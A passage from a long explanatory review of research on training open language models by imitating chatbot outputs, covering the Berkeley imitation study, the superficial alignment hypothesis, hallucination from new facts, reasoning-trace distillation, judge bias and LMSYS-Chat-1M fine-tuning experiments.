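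ROUGE-1 can't show whether the models understood the articles better. A model that writes a summary of about the right length will share more words with the reference than one that rambles. That model still follows the request better, even if its understanding of the article hasn't improved.

### How closely the models copied ChatGPT

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. They also had ChatGPT answer every request a second time, because its answers to the same request vary. The last column shows how closely the two sets of ChatGPT answers agreed.

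| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
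| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 150 million tokens, the model matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as a second ChatGPT response did. Training on 20 million tokens was enough for the whole shift in tone and more than half of the shift on every other measure.

Some of these numbers reflect more than style. The correlation in length of 0.62 means that the model tended to write longer answers where ChatGPT did, so it had learned to adapt the form to the request. The overlap in words depends partly on content, since an off-topic answer will share few words with ChatGPT's. The list measure can't show anything beyond style, because a model that always writes lists would score 100% on it.

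The paper's main example is a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a model's choices according to the rewards that follow, which vary a lot between attempts and make the learning signal noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by also training a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. ChatGPT explains this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the differences are wrong. It describes standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, which is a little harsh, since its opening correctly describes actor-critic methods as combining a policy with a value estimate.

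The Berkeley researchers conclude that style explains the high ratings, because workers without expert knowledge miss errors in a confident, well-organized answer. This is plausible, and the example shows how it could happen, but they didn't measure how often it did. The workers judged answers to open-ended requests, while the benchmarks consisted of exam questions, trivia and programming problems, so an imitation model could answer many of the 255 requests well and still fail the benchmarks. Experts would have had to check the same answers for errors to establish how many of the good ratings were mistakes.

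The models also picked up ChatGPT's caution. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models, the imitation models' outputs became less toxic as the training data grew, because the models learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues count this as part of the teacher's "style" or "persona". But deciding whether to answer a request is a matter of behavior rather than style, and a developer would otherwise have to pay people to write examples of it. Their heading "Imitation models learn style, not content" is therefore too narrow for their results, which also show the models getting better at following requests.

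### From flat scores to better base models

Gudibande and colleagues go on to argue about where developers of open models should spend their effort. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A language model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and ChatGPT got far more from its pre-training than LLaMA did.
2. Fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out what it already knows.
3. Datasets of a chatbot's answers are much too small to make up for weaker pre-training.
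4. Developers should therefore improve base models instead of collecting more answers to imitate.

OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's pre-training data, so the evidence that ChatGPT contained more knowledge than LLaMA is its higher test scores. If ChatGPT's training data included the test questions, those scores overstate the difference. Such contamination is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap appeared on so many benchmarks.

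The 7-point gain from targeted fine-tuning on 6,000 questions fits the view that fine-tuning brings out knowledge a model already has. If five examples in a prompt have the same effect, LLaMA had the knowledge before fine-tuning. The same reasoning makes the ShareGPT-Mix scores weaker evidence about knowledge, since conversational training may have made LLaMA worse at giving short factual answers while leaving its knowledge intact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect something similar and attribute the falling scores to a tension between conversational data and the benchmarks. They leave open whether mixing some pre-training text into the fine-tuning data would prevent the drop.

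"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" says that imitation data might be 1,000 times smaller than pre-training data. The actual gap is larger, since Meta trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as in the largest imitation set. The small size of the imitation sets matters most for facts, because a model can't learn a fact from conversations that never mention it. It matters much less for habits that apply to every answer, such as layout and tone, which changed a lot after 20 million tokens.

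The last step has the weakest support. The charts of scores against model size have three points, and the smallest model, GPT-2, belongs to an older family that OpenAI trained on different text. Only the comparison between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B comes close to isolating the effect of size. In that comparison, training on good data sometimes raised scores more than using the larger model did. LLaMA-7B scored 22 on Natural Questions after the targeted training, compared with 20 for untuned LLaMA-13B. On news summaries, LLaMA-7B trained on ShareGPT-Mix scored 28.7, compared with 27.3 for untuned LLaMA-13B.

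Their data do support the narrower conclusion that adding more of the same general conversations did little, while a larger base model helped on every benchmark they charted. Pre-training a stronger base model costs vastly more than fine-tuning one, and they did not compare gains per dollar, so the data can't show which is the better use of a developer's money. Later studies with other base models and data have produced evidence on both sides.

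The researchers acknowledge that they tried only supervised fine-tuning on answers they could collect easily. A developer could instead have the stronger model judge the weaker model's answers and use the judgments for preference training, or could choose requests that expose the weaker model's gaps. The researchers also didn't test the other two parts of a conversation log, since they never gave real users' requests to a better teacher or used follow-up messages as feedback.

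The conclusion became milder between the two versions. In the 2023 abstract, the researchers call imitation "a false promise". In the 2024 abstract, they accept that it can help train models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but they still say it falls short in many ways and recommend better base models.

### Can fine-tuning teach a model to guess?

Gudibande and colleagues also warn that imitating a better model could do harm, because training on a teacher's answers that contain facts the student doesn't know may teach the student to guess. They credit this idea to several people, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The Decoder's report on one of Schulman's talks describes a type of hallucination in which a model completes a familiar pattern and fails to express its uncertainty.

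If LLaMA learned during pre-training who owns "Baby Shark", training it to answer "SmartStudy" strengthens its tendency to recall learned facts. If it didn't, training still rewards it for producing a name it has no basis for, and after many such examples it may learn to supply a plausible company whenever someone asks who owns something. Training it to say "I don't know" wherever ChatGPT does wouldn't solve the problem, because the two models have different gaps in their knowledge.

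The Berkeley experiment didn't test this. Natural Questions gives zero points for both a wrong guess and "I don't know", so guessing instead of admitting ignorance can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test and named the Berkeley paper among the sources of the idea. They used a base version of PaLM 2, a Google model, and questions about people, places and works from the database Wikidata. First they established what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

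- reliably known: the most probable answer was always right
- sometimes known: the most probable answer was right with some sets of examples
- barely known: only sampled answers were ever right
- unknown: no answer was right

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group, and another on a natural mixture. They measured accuracy on new questions at the best point in training, usually after 5 to 10 passes, and again after 50 passes, when the model had learned every training example.

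| Training questions | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Reliably known test questions, best point | Reliably known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Barely known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

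Learning new facts made the model worse at using the ones it already knew. After 50 passes over unknown facts, it gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so little of this damage had appeared by the point in training when it performed best.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results, using datasets with different proportions of unknown facts:

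$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown to the model, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6 once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until it has learned the rest, the prediction falls to 36.4.

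The experiment supports the view that fine-tuning brings out knowledge the model already has. Surprisingly, training on facts the model only sometimes recalled worked better than training on facts it always recalled, mainly because it improved the model's answers to other questions it was unsure about.

Later work suggests how the harm arises. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes one study in which fine-tuned models answered questions beyond their knowledge by imitating the answers in training examples that had also been unfamiliar to them. In another study it summarizes, learning new facts made a model more likely to produce the names in those facts, even in unrelated contexts.

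Guessing probably doesn't explain the Berkeley models' drop on Natural Questions, because each model saw its data only once. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, training on unknown facts did harm after many passes. The comparison is loose, because the Berkeley models learned from long conversational answers and possibly with a much higher learning rate.

Removing the unknown facts before training also prevented most of the harm, but doing this for a conversation log would take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers to each question to classify a single fact as known or unknown, and one ChatGPT reply in ShareGPT can contain dozens of facts. The filtering would also need to be repeated for each new base model, because the unknown facts differ between models.

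## Later tests of whether imitation teaches only style

The Berkeley researchers based their conclusion on one mixture of conversations and one way of training. The following month, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published a much broader comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned LLaMA models on twelve datasets, one at a time, and gave every model the same tests.

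### ShareGPT against eleven other datasets

Besides ShareGPT, the datasets included FLAN v2; CoT ("chain of thought"), a set of academic problems with worked solutions written by people; and Open Assistant, a set of conversations that people wrote from scratch. Other datasets paired invented requests with answers from OpenAI models. The table shows half of the 13B models.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
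|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
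| *ShareGPT's rank out of 12* | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | 11th | 3rd | 1st |

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA consists of questions in 11 languages about a provided passage. For HumanEval, the model had ten attempts at each program. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

ShareGPT had the highest win rate and the best average of the twelve. It also raised scores on four of the five answer-scored tests, including MMLU by 7.0 points and GSM8K by 12.5. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, but a gain that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The Berkeley models started from the same LLaMA-13B, but their scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval stayed flat.

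Some of the MMLU gain may come from better request-following. Wang and colleagues gave the models no solved examples, and untuned LLaMA-13B scored 42.3 instead of the 47.0 that Zheng and colleagues report with five examples. This explanation fits GSM8K less well, because that prompt contained eight worked solutions. ChatGPT usually explains its steps when a user asks for a calculation, so the ShareGPT conversations may have contained a fair amount of worked reasoning.

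The exception is TyDiQA, where training on ShareGPT lowered the 13B model's score by 12.7 points and the 65B model's by 25.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models lost some of their ability in other languages, since most of the datasets contain little besides English. Answer length could also be responsible, because TyDiQA measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score. The four datasets that raised TyDiQA scores all have answers averaging under 100 tokens, while ShareGPT's average 358.

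Open Assistant is a useful control because no chatbot wrote its answers. The model trained on it won 58.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons but gained only 1.0 point on MMLU and 0.5 on GSM8K, close to the pattern the Berkeley researchers described. LLaMA must have learned more from ShareGPT than how to sound like a helpful assistant, since Open Assistant taught that too.

The two Alpaca datasets in the table have the same number of invented requests, but text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in Alpaca and GPT-4, a better teacher, wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Using GPT-4 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 41.2 points, GSM8K by 7.0, HumanEval by 6.7 and MMLU by 1.9. GPT-4's answers are also two and a half times as long, which probably helped most with the AlpacaEval judge.

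With the 65B model, the MMLU gain from training on ShareGPT shrank to 2.6 points, consistent with the Vicuna scores for larger models. The gains on GSM8K (9.0 points) and HumanEval (9.3 points) held up much better, so ShareGPT's benefit in mathematics and programming is not limited to small models.

Wang and colleagues reply directly to the Berkeley paper by Gudibande and colleagues. They argue that because scores varied so much between datasets, imitation could still bring large improvements if the data covers enough skills. But they agree that the base model matters, and their evidence for this is better. They trained four base models of nearly equal size on the same mixture of datasets. Average scores across the tests rose with the amount of pre-training data, from 22.2 for OPT 6.7B (180 billion tokens) to 26.2 for Pythia 6.9B (300 billion), 38.3 for LLaMA-7B (1 trillion) and 45.7 for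 Llama 2 7B (2 trillion).

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In May 2023, a group led by Meta had made a more general version of the Berkeley argument in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means only turning a base model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough for this.

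LIMA is LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. Most came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and stories on Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a consistent, helpful tone. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. These percentages include ties, as does the Berkeley group's 70%.

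Zhou and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on increasing numbers of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness did not improve even with sixteen times as much data. Filtering the answers for quality and style did raise the average rating, by half a point on a six-point scale.

None of these measurements compares the model's answers with known correct answers. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna plateaued in the same way while Vicuna's MMLU score kept rising, so flat ratings don't prove that a model has stopped learning.

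Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. The fine-tuned model first answers a request. For each token in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and check how highly it ranks the token the fine-tuned model chose.

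Lin and colleagues found that, across 1,000 requests, the base version of Llama 2 7B and Meta's chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. They repeated the comparison with two other pairs, including Llama 2 7B and a Vicuna model trained from it. In every pair, only 5–7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organize an answer or begin a refusal. The facts mostly appeared at positions where the two models agreed.

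This is good evidence that Vicuna's answers draw mainly on what Llama 2 already contained, but weaker evidence that the changes are superficial. A 250-token answer would still contain 12 to 18 strongly shifted tokens, and one of them may determine whether the answer is right. The base model is also given the fine-tuned model's preceding words at every position, so the test doesn't show whether it could reach the answer alone. If a solution begins with choosing the right method, the base model may predict every later step and still be unable to choose that method without help.

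Lin and colleagues then tried to turn base models into assistants without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three carefully styled example answers in the prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factual accuracy and other qualities, and ChatGPT rated safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.46 for Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT. The 1,011-token prompt therefore produced over 90% of the improvement that training on ShareGPT did.

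URIAL also raised Llama 2's rating for factual accuracy from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt can't have taught the model facts about hundreds of unrelated subjects. The prompt probably helped the model use what it already knew, and GPT-4 probably also rated better-looking answers as more accurate. Lin and colleagues found that the open models remained weak in mathematics and coding, and accepted that these tasks may still need fine-tuning.

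### Why more examples can still help

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on such tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that require two steps, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. Their scores rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

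$$\text{Score} \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this formula, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 4, the factor would be about 1.19. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the formula can hold only over a limited range, but the researchers saw no early plateau like the one *LIMA* reports.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. On GSM8K, the LIMA model solved 14.7% of the problems and the copy trained on mathematics solved 46.5%. On the two-step questions, the scores were 21% and 36%. The number of examples was equal, so the difference came from what the examples contained.

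To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, whereas reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. They also report that reasoning errors correlate with the total number of errors more closely than formatting errors do, with $r^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.93 in mathematics. The different rates of decline are more persuasive than this comparison, which adds little because both values are high and each rests on only four models.

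They also tested how well models use new information. With a recent news item in the prompt, untuned Llama 3 8B correctly answered 34 of 100 two-step questions about it. It answered 48 after training on LIMA's examples and 71 after training on earlier two-step questions, which contained none of the news. General chat examples therefore accounted for over a third of the improvement, and practice at this kind of reasoning accounted for the rest.

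This experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning creates an ability from nothing. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the dispute depends on an undefined term, because the original hypothesis doesn't specify what score counts as having a capability. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a chosen score:

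$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P$ a program that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough to reach $\delta$, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so the measurements are upper limits.

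The untuned models in this study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the score of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the score kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

Both sides can therefore be right. Very little information may bring out most of a modern base model's ability in mathematics, while the rest can still require a great deal of training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that post-trained models needed only around 10,000 bits to come close to their best scores. That may be partly because the developers had already included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training.

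### Imitating worked reasoning

A chat answer often gives only a result and a short explanation. A reasoning trace also records the intermediate steps, including failed attempts and corrections. Researchers usually call training on such traces distillation, but it is a form of imitation. An early example is Orca, a 2023 model that, according to *TraceForge* (2026), learned from explanation traces generated by larger models.

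The approach became much more prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model performed about as well in mathematics as o1, then a leading OpenAI model. DeepSeek developed R1's reasoning through reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned smaller open models on R1's outputs. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), which used the 7B version of these smaller models, reports that the training set had 800,000 examples.

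The 14B version does well on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 24 runs on the 2024 problems, with an average score of 70.0% and a range of 56.7% to 80.0%. A developer who ran the test only once could therefore report a score ten points too high or too low. The average also doesn't show how much the model gained from R1's traces, because that depends on its score before it was trained on them.

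Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, did measure the student models' performance before fine-tuning. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers and found 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. They then fine-tuned one copy of each student model on the solutions with right answers and another on those with wrong answers.

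Training on the wrong solutions improved mathematics performance 94.7% as much as training on the right ones. The models also improved on tests outside mathematics. The scores below are averages over MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Student model | Before | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
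| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

Some of the base models' gains came from giving usable answers more often rather than from better reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 16.2 on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options should give 25, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct result is the best evidence in the table because Meta had already trained that model as an assistant, and it still gained about six points.

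The comparison of right and wrong solutions isn't perfectly controlled either. Qwen3-4B presumably made more mistakes on harder problems, so the wrong solutions probably came from a harder set of problems and may have been longer. These differences could have offset some of the harm from the errors. Even so, it is hard to see how the students could have gained so much from wrong solutions if they were mainly learning correct answers.

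Yu and colleagues have three further results that point the same way:

- After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% of the training problems, up from 13.1%. If it had memorized the wrong answers, its score should have fallen.
- With the total number of solutions held roughly constant, 500 problems worked about as well as 16,000.
- Training Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight helped about as much as training them on a random selection.

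The paper concludes that student models learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing through a long derivation, and use it to organize knowledge they already have. This "behavioral hypothesis" closely resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, except that the "format" the model learns is a method for solving problems.

### Why reasoning traces helped more than chat answers

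A model that learns from a chatbot that 17 × 24 is 408 has learned one product. A reasoning trace might instead split the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two. Each step is easy, and the model can read its earlier steps when it writes the next one. If it learns to split problems this way, it can use the same method on 18 × 23. Here the form of the answer affects whether it is correct, whereas a bulleted list or a confident tone does little to help a model find a fact it doesn't know.

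Such a habit, like layout and tone, appears in nearly every training example, which explains why 500 problems could be enough. The amount of text can't explain the difference from the Berkeley experiment, because the correct solutions in the study by Yu and colleagues total only about 30 million tokens, a fifth of Berkeley's largest imitation set.

Training on longer solutions can produce larger gains. Yu and colleagues got their best results from solutions that averaged 9,062 tokens and often included words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The solutions in the right-and-wrong comparison averaged 1,337 tokens.

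Checkable problems let developers remove wrong solutions before training, as DeepSeek did with about 600,000 traces. This filter may matter less than developers assumed, because the difference between training on right and wrong solutions was small. Checkable problems also make it much easier to tell whether a student model has improved.

Yu and colleagues also used newer base models with far more pre-training than the original LLaMA, which probably helped, as the Berkeley researchers would have predicted. But worked solutions were already effective in 2023, when Wang and colleagues found that training on the CoT dataset raised LLaMA-13B's GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0. Those solutions averaged only 53 tokens and were written by people rather than a stronger model.

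A student may not need to see the teacher's private reasoning. Companies generally hide it, so a log of a modern chatbot contains only the visible answer. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) describes a way to train on a teacher's actions in long tasks, such as the commands it runs while repairing software, with the reasoning left blank. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, and with OpenAI's short summaries of its reasoning, Qwen3-4B rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of tasks that involve several apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. This result fits the explanation above because the actions are themselves intermediate steps, but it shows that the steps needn't be written as thoughts.

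These gains refute the broadest reading of the Berkeley paper, that imitation can't make a model more capable. They fit its narrower finding that a model can gain from imitation on targeted questions, since mathematics problems and software repairs are also targeted data. However, the student models trained on mathematics also improved at science and programming, which the Berkeley experiment gave no reason to expect.

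The results are consistent with the claim about knowledge. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was smaller than several of its students and half of its solutions were wrong, so it can't have supplied much knowledge that the students lacked. A distilled model may solve many more problems and still fail factual questions, such as who owns "Baby Shark".

Student models can also copy the form of reasoning without its function. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that distilled models reproduce the length of their teachers' reasoning traces but don't learn when length is useful. Ordinary instruction-tuned models scored 0.53 on a correlation measure that the paper calls cognitive alignment, while distilled models scored 0.34. The extra length matters to users, who pay for the tokens and wait for them. It doesn't cancel the gains on tests that score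 only the answer, because a model can reason wastefully and still reach the right answer more often.

### How well judges' ratings track other abilities

The models that Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples also show how inaccurate a model judge can be. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answer on 84.4% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics model's on 0.24%, although the mathematics model solved three times as many. From the gap in accuracy, only the mathematics model was right on at least 31.8% of the problems. Even if every "neither" verdict fell on those problems, GPT-4o would still have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on about one problem in six. The prompt, borrowed from *LIMA*, was for comparing general chat answers, and a judge told to check the arithmetic would probably have done better.

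*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by Feuer and colleagues, presents this preference for style as a general failure of language-model judges. The scores that Wang and colleagues published for their twelve 13B models show where the problem lies. The table gives correlations, calculated from these scores, between AlpacaEval win rates and each of the other measures.

| Test | Correlation with AlpacaEval win rate |
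|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 0.92 |
| ToxiGen (share of non-toxic outputs) | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 0.72 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | 0.18 |
| TyDiQA | −0.82 |

With only twelve models, chance could easily produce a correlation below about 0.58. The MMLU correlation falls to zero without the weakest dataset, Self-Instruct. Among these models, win rates therefore barely predicted knowledge or mathematics, but predicted safety and truthfulness well.

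The high correlations don't mean that GPT-4 was checking for safety. The datasets with the highest win rates were ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Open Assistant, whose long, careful answers also teach a model to refuse and to hedge. Training on ShareGPT cut LLaMA-13B's toxic outputs from 82.6% to 2.5% and raised its TruthfulQA score from 23.6 to 60.0. The correlations might disappear among models that were all equally cautious. Wang and colleagues found an even stronger correlation, 0.96, between win rates and the average number of unique tokens per answer.

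Human preferences can also differ from a stricter check of the same answers. Wang and colleagues had 18 researchers and students judge answers to 332 requests. An answer counted as acceptable only if it fulfilled the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. A 65B model trained only on human-written data gave more acceptable answers than a 7B model whose training data included ShareGPT, but the smaller model had the higher AlpacaEval win rate, 48.6% against 43.4%.

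## Llama 2 models trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

LMSYS and the WildChat team each tested their own corpus as training data in nearly identical experiments. Both teams fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on logged answers and compared the result with Meta's Llama-2-chat and with a version of Vicuna that LMSYS had trained from Llama 2 on ShareGPT. The main test was MT-Bench, and only LMSYS also reported MMLU scores.

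### Two subsets of LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues trained HighQuality-7B on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. To train Upvote-7B, they used visitors' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (5-shot) | Gain over base | MT-Bench | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base model) | none | 42.4 | | 3.95 | |
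| Llama-2-7B-chat | not given | 45.8 | +3.4 | 6.27 | +2.32 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 370 million | 49.8 | +7.4 | 6.17 | +2.22 |
| HighQuality-7B | 33 million | 47.7 | +5.3 | 6.03 | +2.08 |
| Upvote-7B | 19 million | 45.0 | +2.6 | 5.86 | +1.91 |

HighQuality-7B was trained on 9% as much text as Vicuna and achieved 94% of Vicuna's gain on MT-Bench and 72% of its gain on MMLU. Upvote-7B used 5% as much text and achieved 86% of the MT-Bench gain and 35% of the MMLU gain. LMSYS had seen the same pattern when it trained the original LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT data. A small amount was enough to get good ratings from GPT-4, but MMLU scores kept rising with more data.

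Zheng and colleagues conclude from HighQuality-7B's scores that the requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about as good as those in ShareGPT. The MT-Bench score only weakly supports this, because LLaMA-7B trained on 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations had already scored within 0.05 points of LLaMA-7B trained on the full collection. A fairer test would have compared HighQuality-7B with a model trained on 33 million tokens of ShareGPT.

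The answers in the two datasets also came from different models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 2 account for only 17,123 conversations in the whole corpus, so most of the 45,000 must have come from other models, probably earlier versions of Claude. ShareGPT's answers came from ChatGPT.

The choice of base model affected scores about as much as the choice of teacher. Vicuna-7B scored 2.7 points higher on MMLU and 0.17 higher on MT-Bench when LMSYS built it on Llama 2 instead of LLaMA. HighQuality-7B happened to lead Upvote-7B by the same margins.

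### What Upvote-7B says about votes and teachers

Zheng and colleagues describe Upvote-7B's performance as markedly lower than HighQuality-7B's and attribute the difference to the quality of the open models' answers. The 2.7-point gap on MMLU is more than four standard errors, so the choice of questions can't easily explain it. But HighQuality-7B was also trained on 74% more text, and in the ShareGPT runs, MMLU scores rose with the amount of training text.

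The better teachers helped surprisingly little on MT-Bench. Vicuna-13B, the most heavily used open model on the site, scored 6.39 in LMSYS's earlier tests, compared with 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. Vicuna was thus at least 1.5 points behind both GPT models, but the students of the weaker and stronger teachers differed by only 0.17. The votes may have helped by picking out the open models' better answers, or a 7B model may have been unable to learn much more from a stronger teacher.

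The experiment can't separate these explanations, because LMSYS didn't train a model on 39,000 randomly chosen open-model conversations. A Chatbot Arena vote only compares two answers, so a visitor may vote for a wrong answer because the other is worse. Visitors can also miss errors in a fluent answer, just as crowd workers can. At most, the result suggests that user approval didn't make up for weaker teachers and less text.

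Upvote-7B wasn't independent of OpenAI's models either. The site's three most-used models had all been trained on OpenAI models' answers, so much of what Upvote-7B learned probably came indirectly from OpenAI's models. Other researchers can't rebuild its training set from the public corpus because the corpus leaves out the votes.

### Could test questions explain the gains?

LMSYS warns that the corpus may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, which is a bigger concern for the MT-Bench results. On MMLU, HighQuality-7B answered about 740 more questions correctly than the base model, out of roughly 14,000. The base model already answered 42% of the questions correctly, so memorization alone could explain the gain only if about 1,300 questions had leaked with correct answers, or one in every 35 training conversations. That seems unlikely, but it isn't impossible, because Zheng and colleagues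 found clusters of near-identical messages that users may have submitted in bulk with scripts.

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so even a few leaking into the training data could affect the model's score. If the model had seen five of them and scored three points higher on each as a result, its average would rise by 0.19. LMSYS was still collecting conversations when it published MT-Bench in June 2023, and it says most of its visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. These users are more likely than most to paste in benchmark questions.

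### A gain on a narrower task

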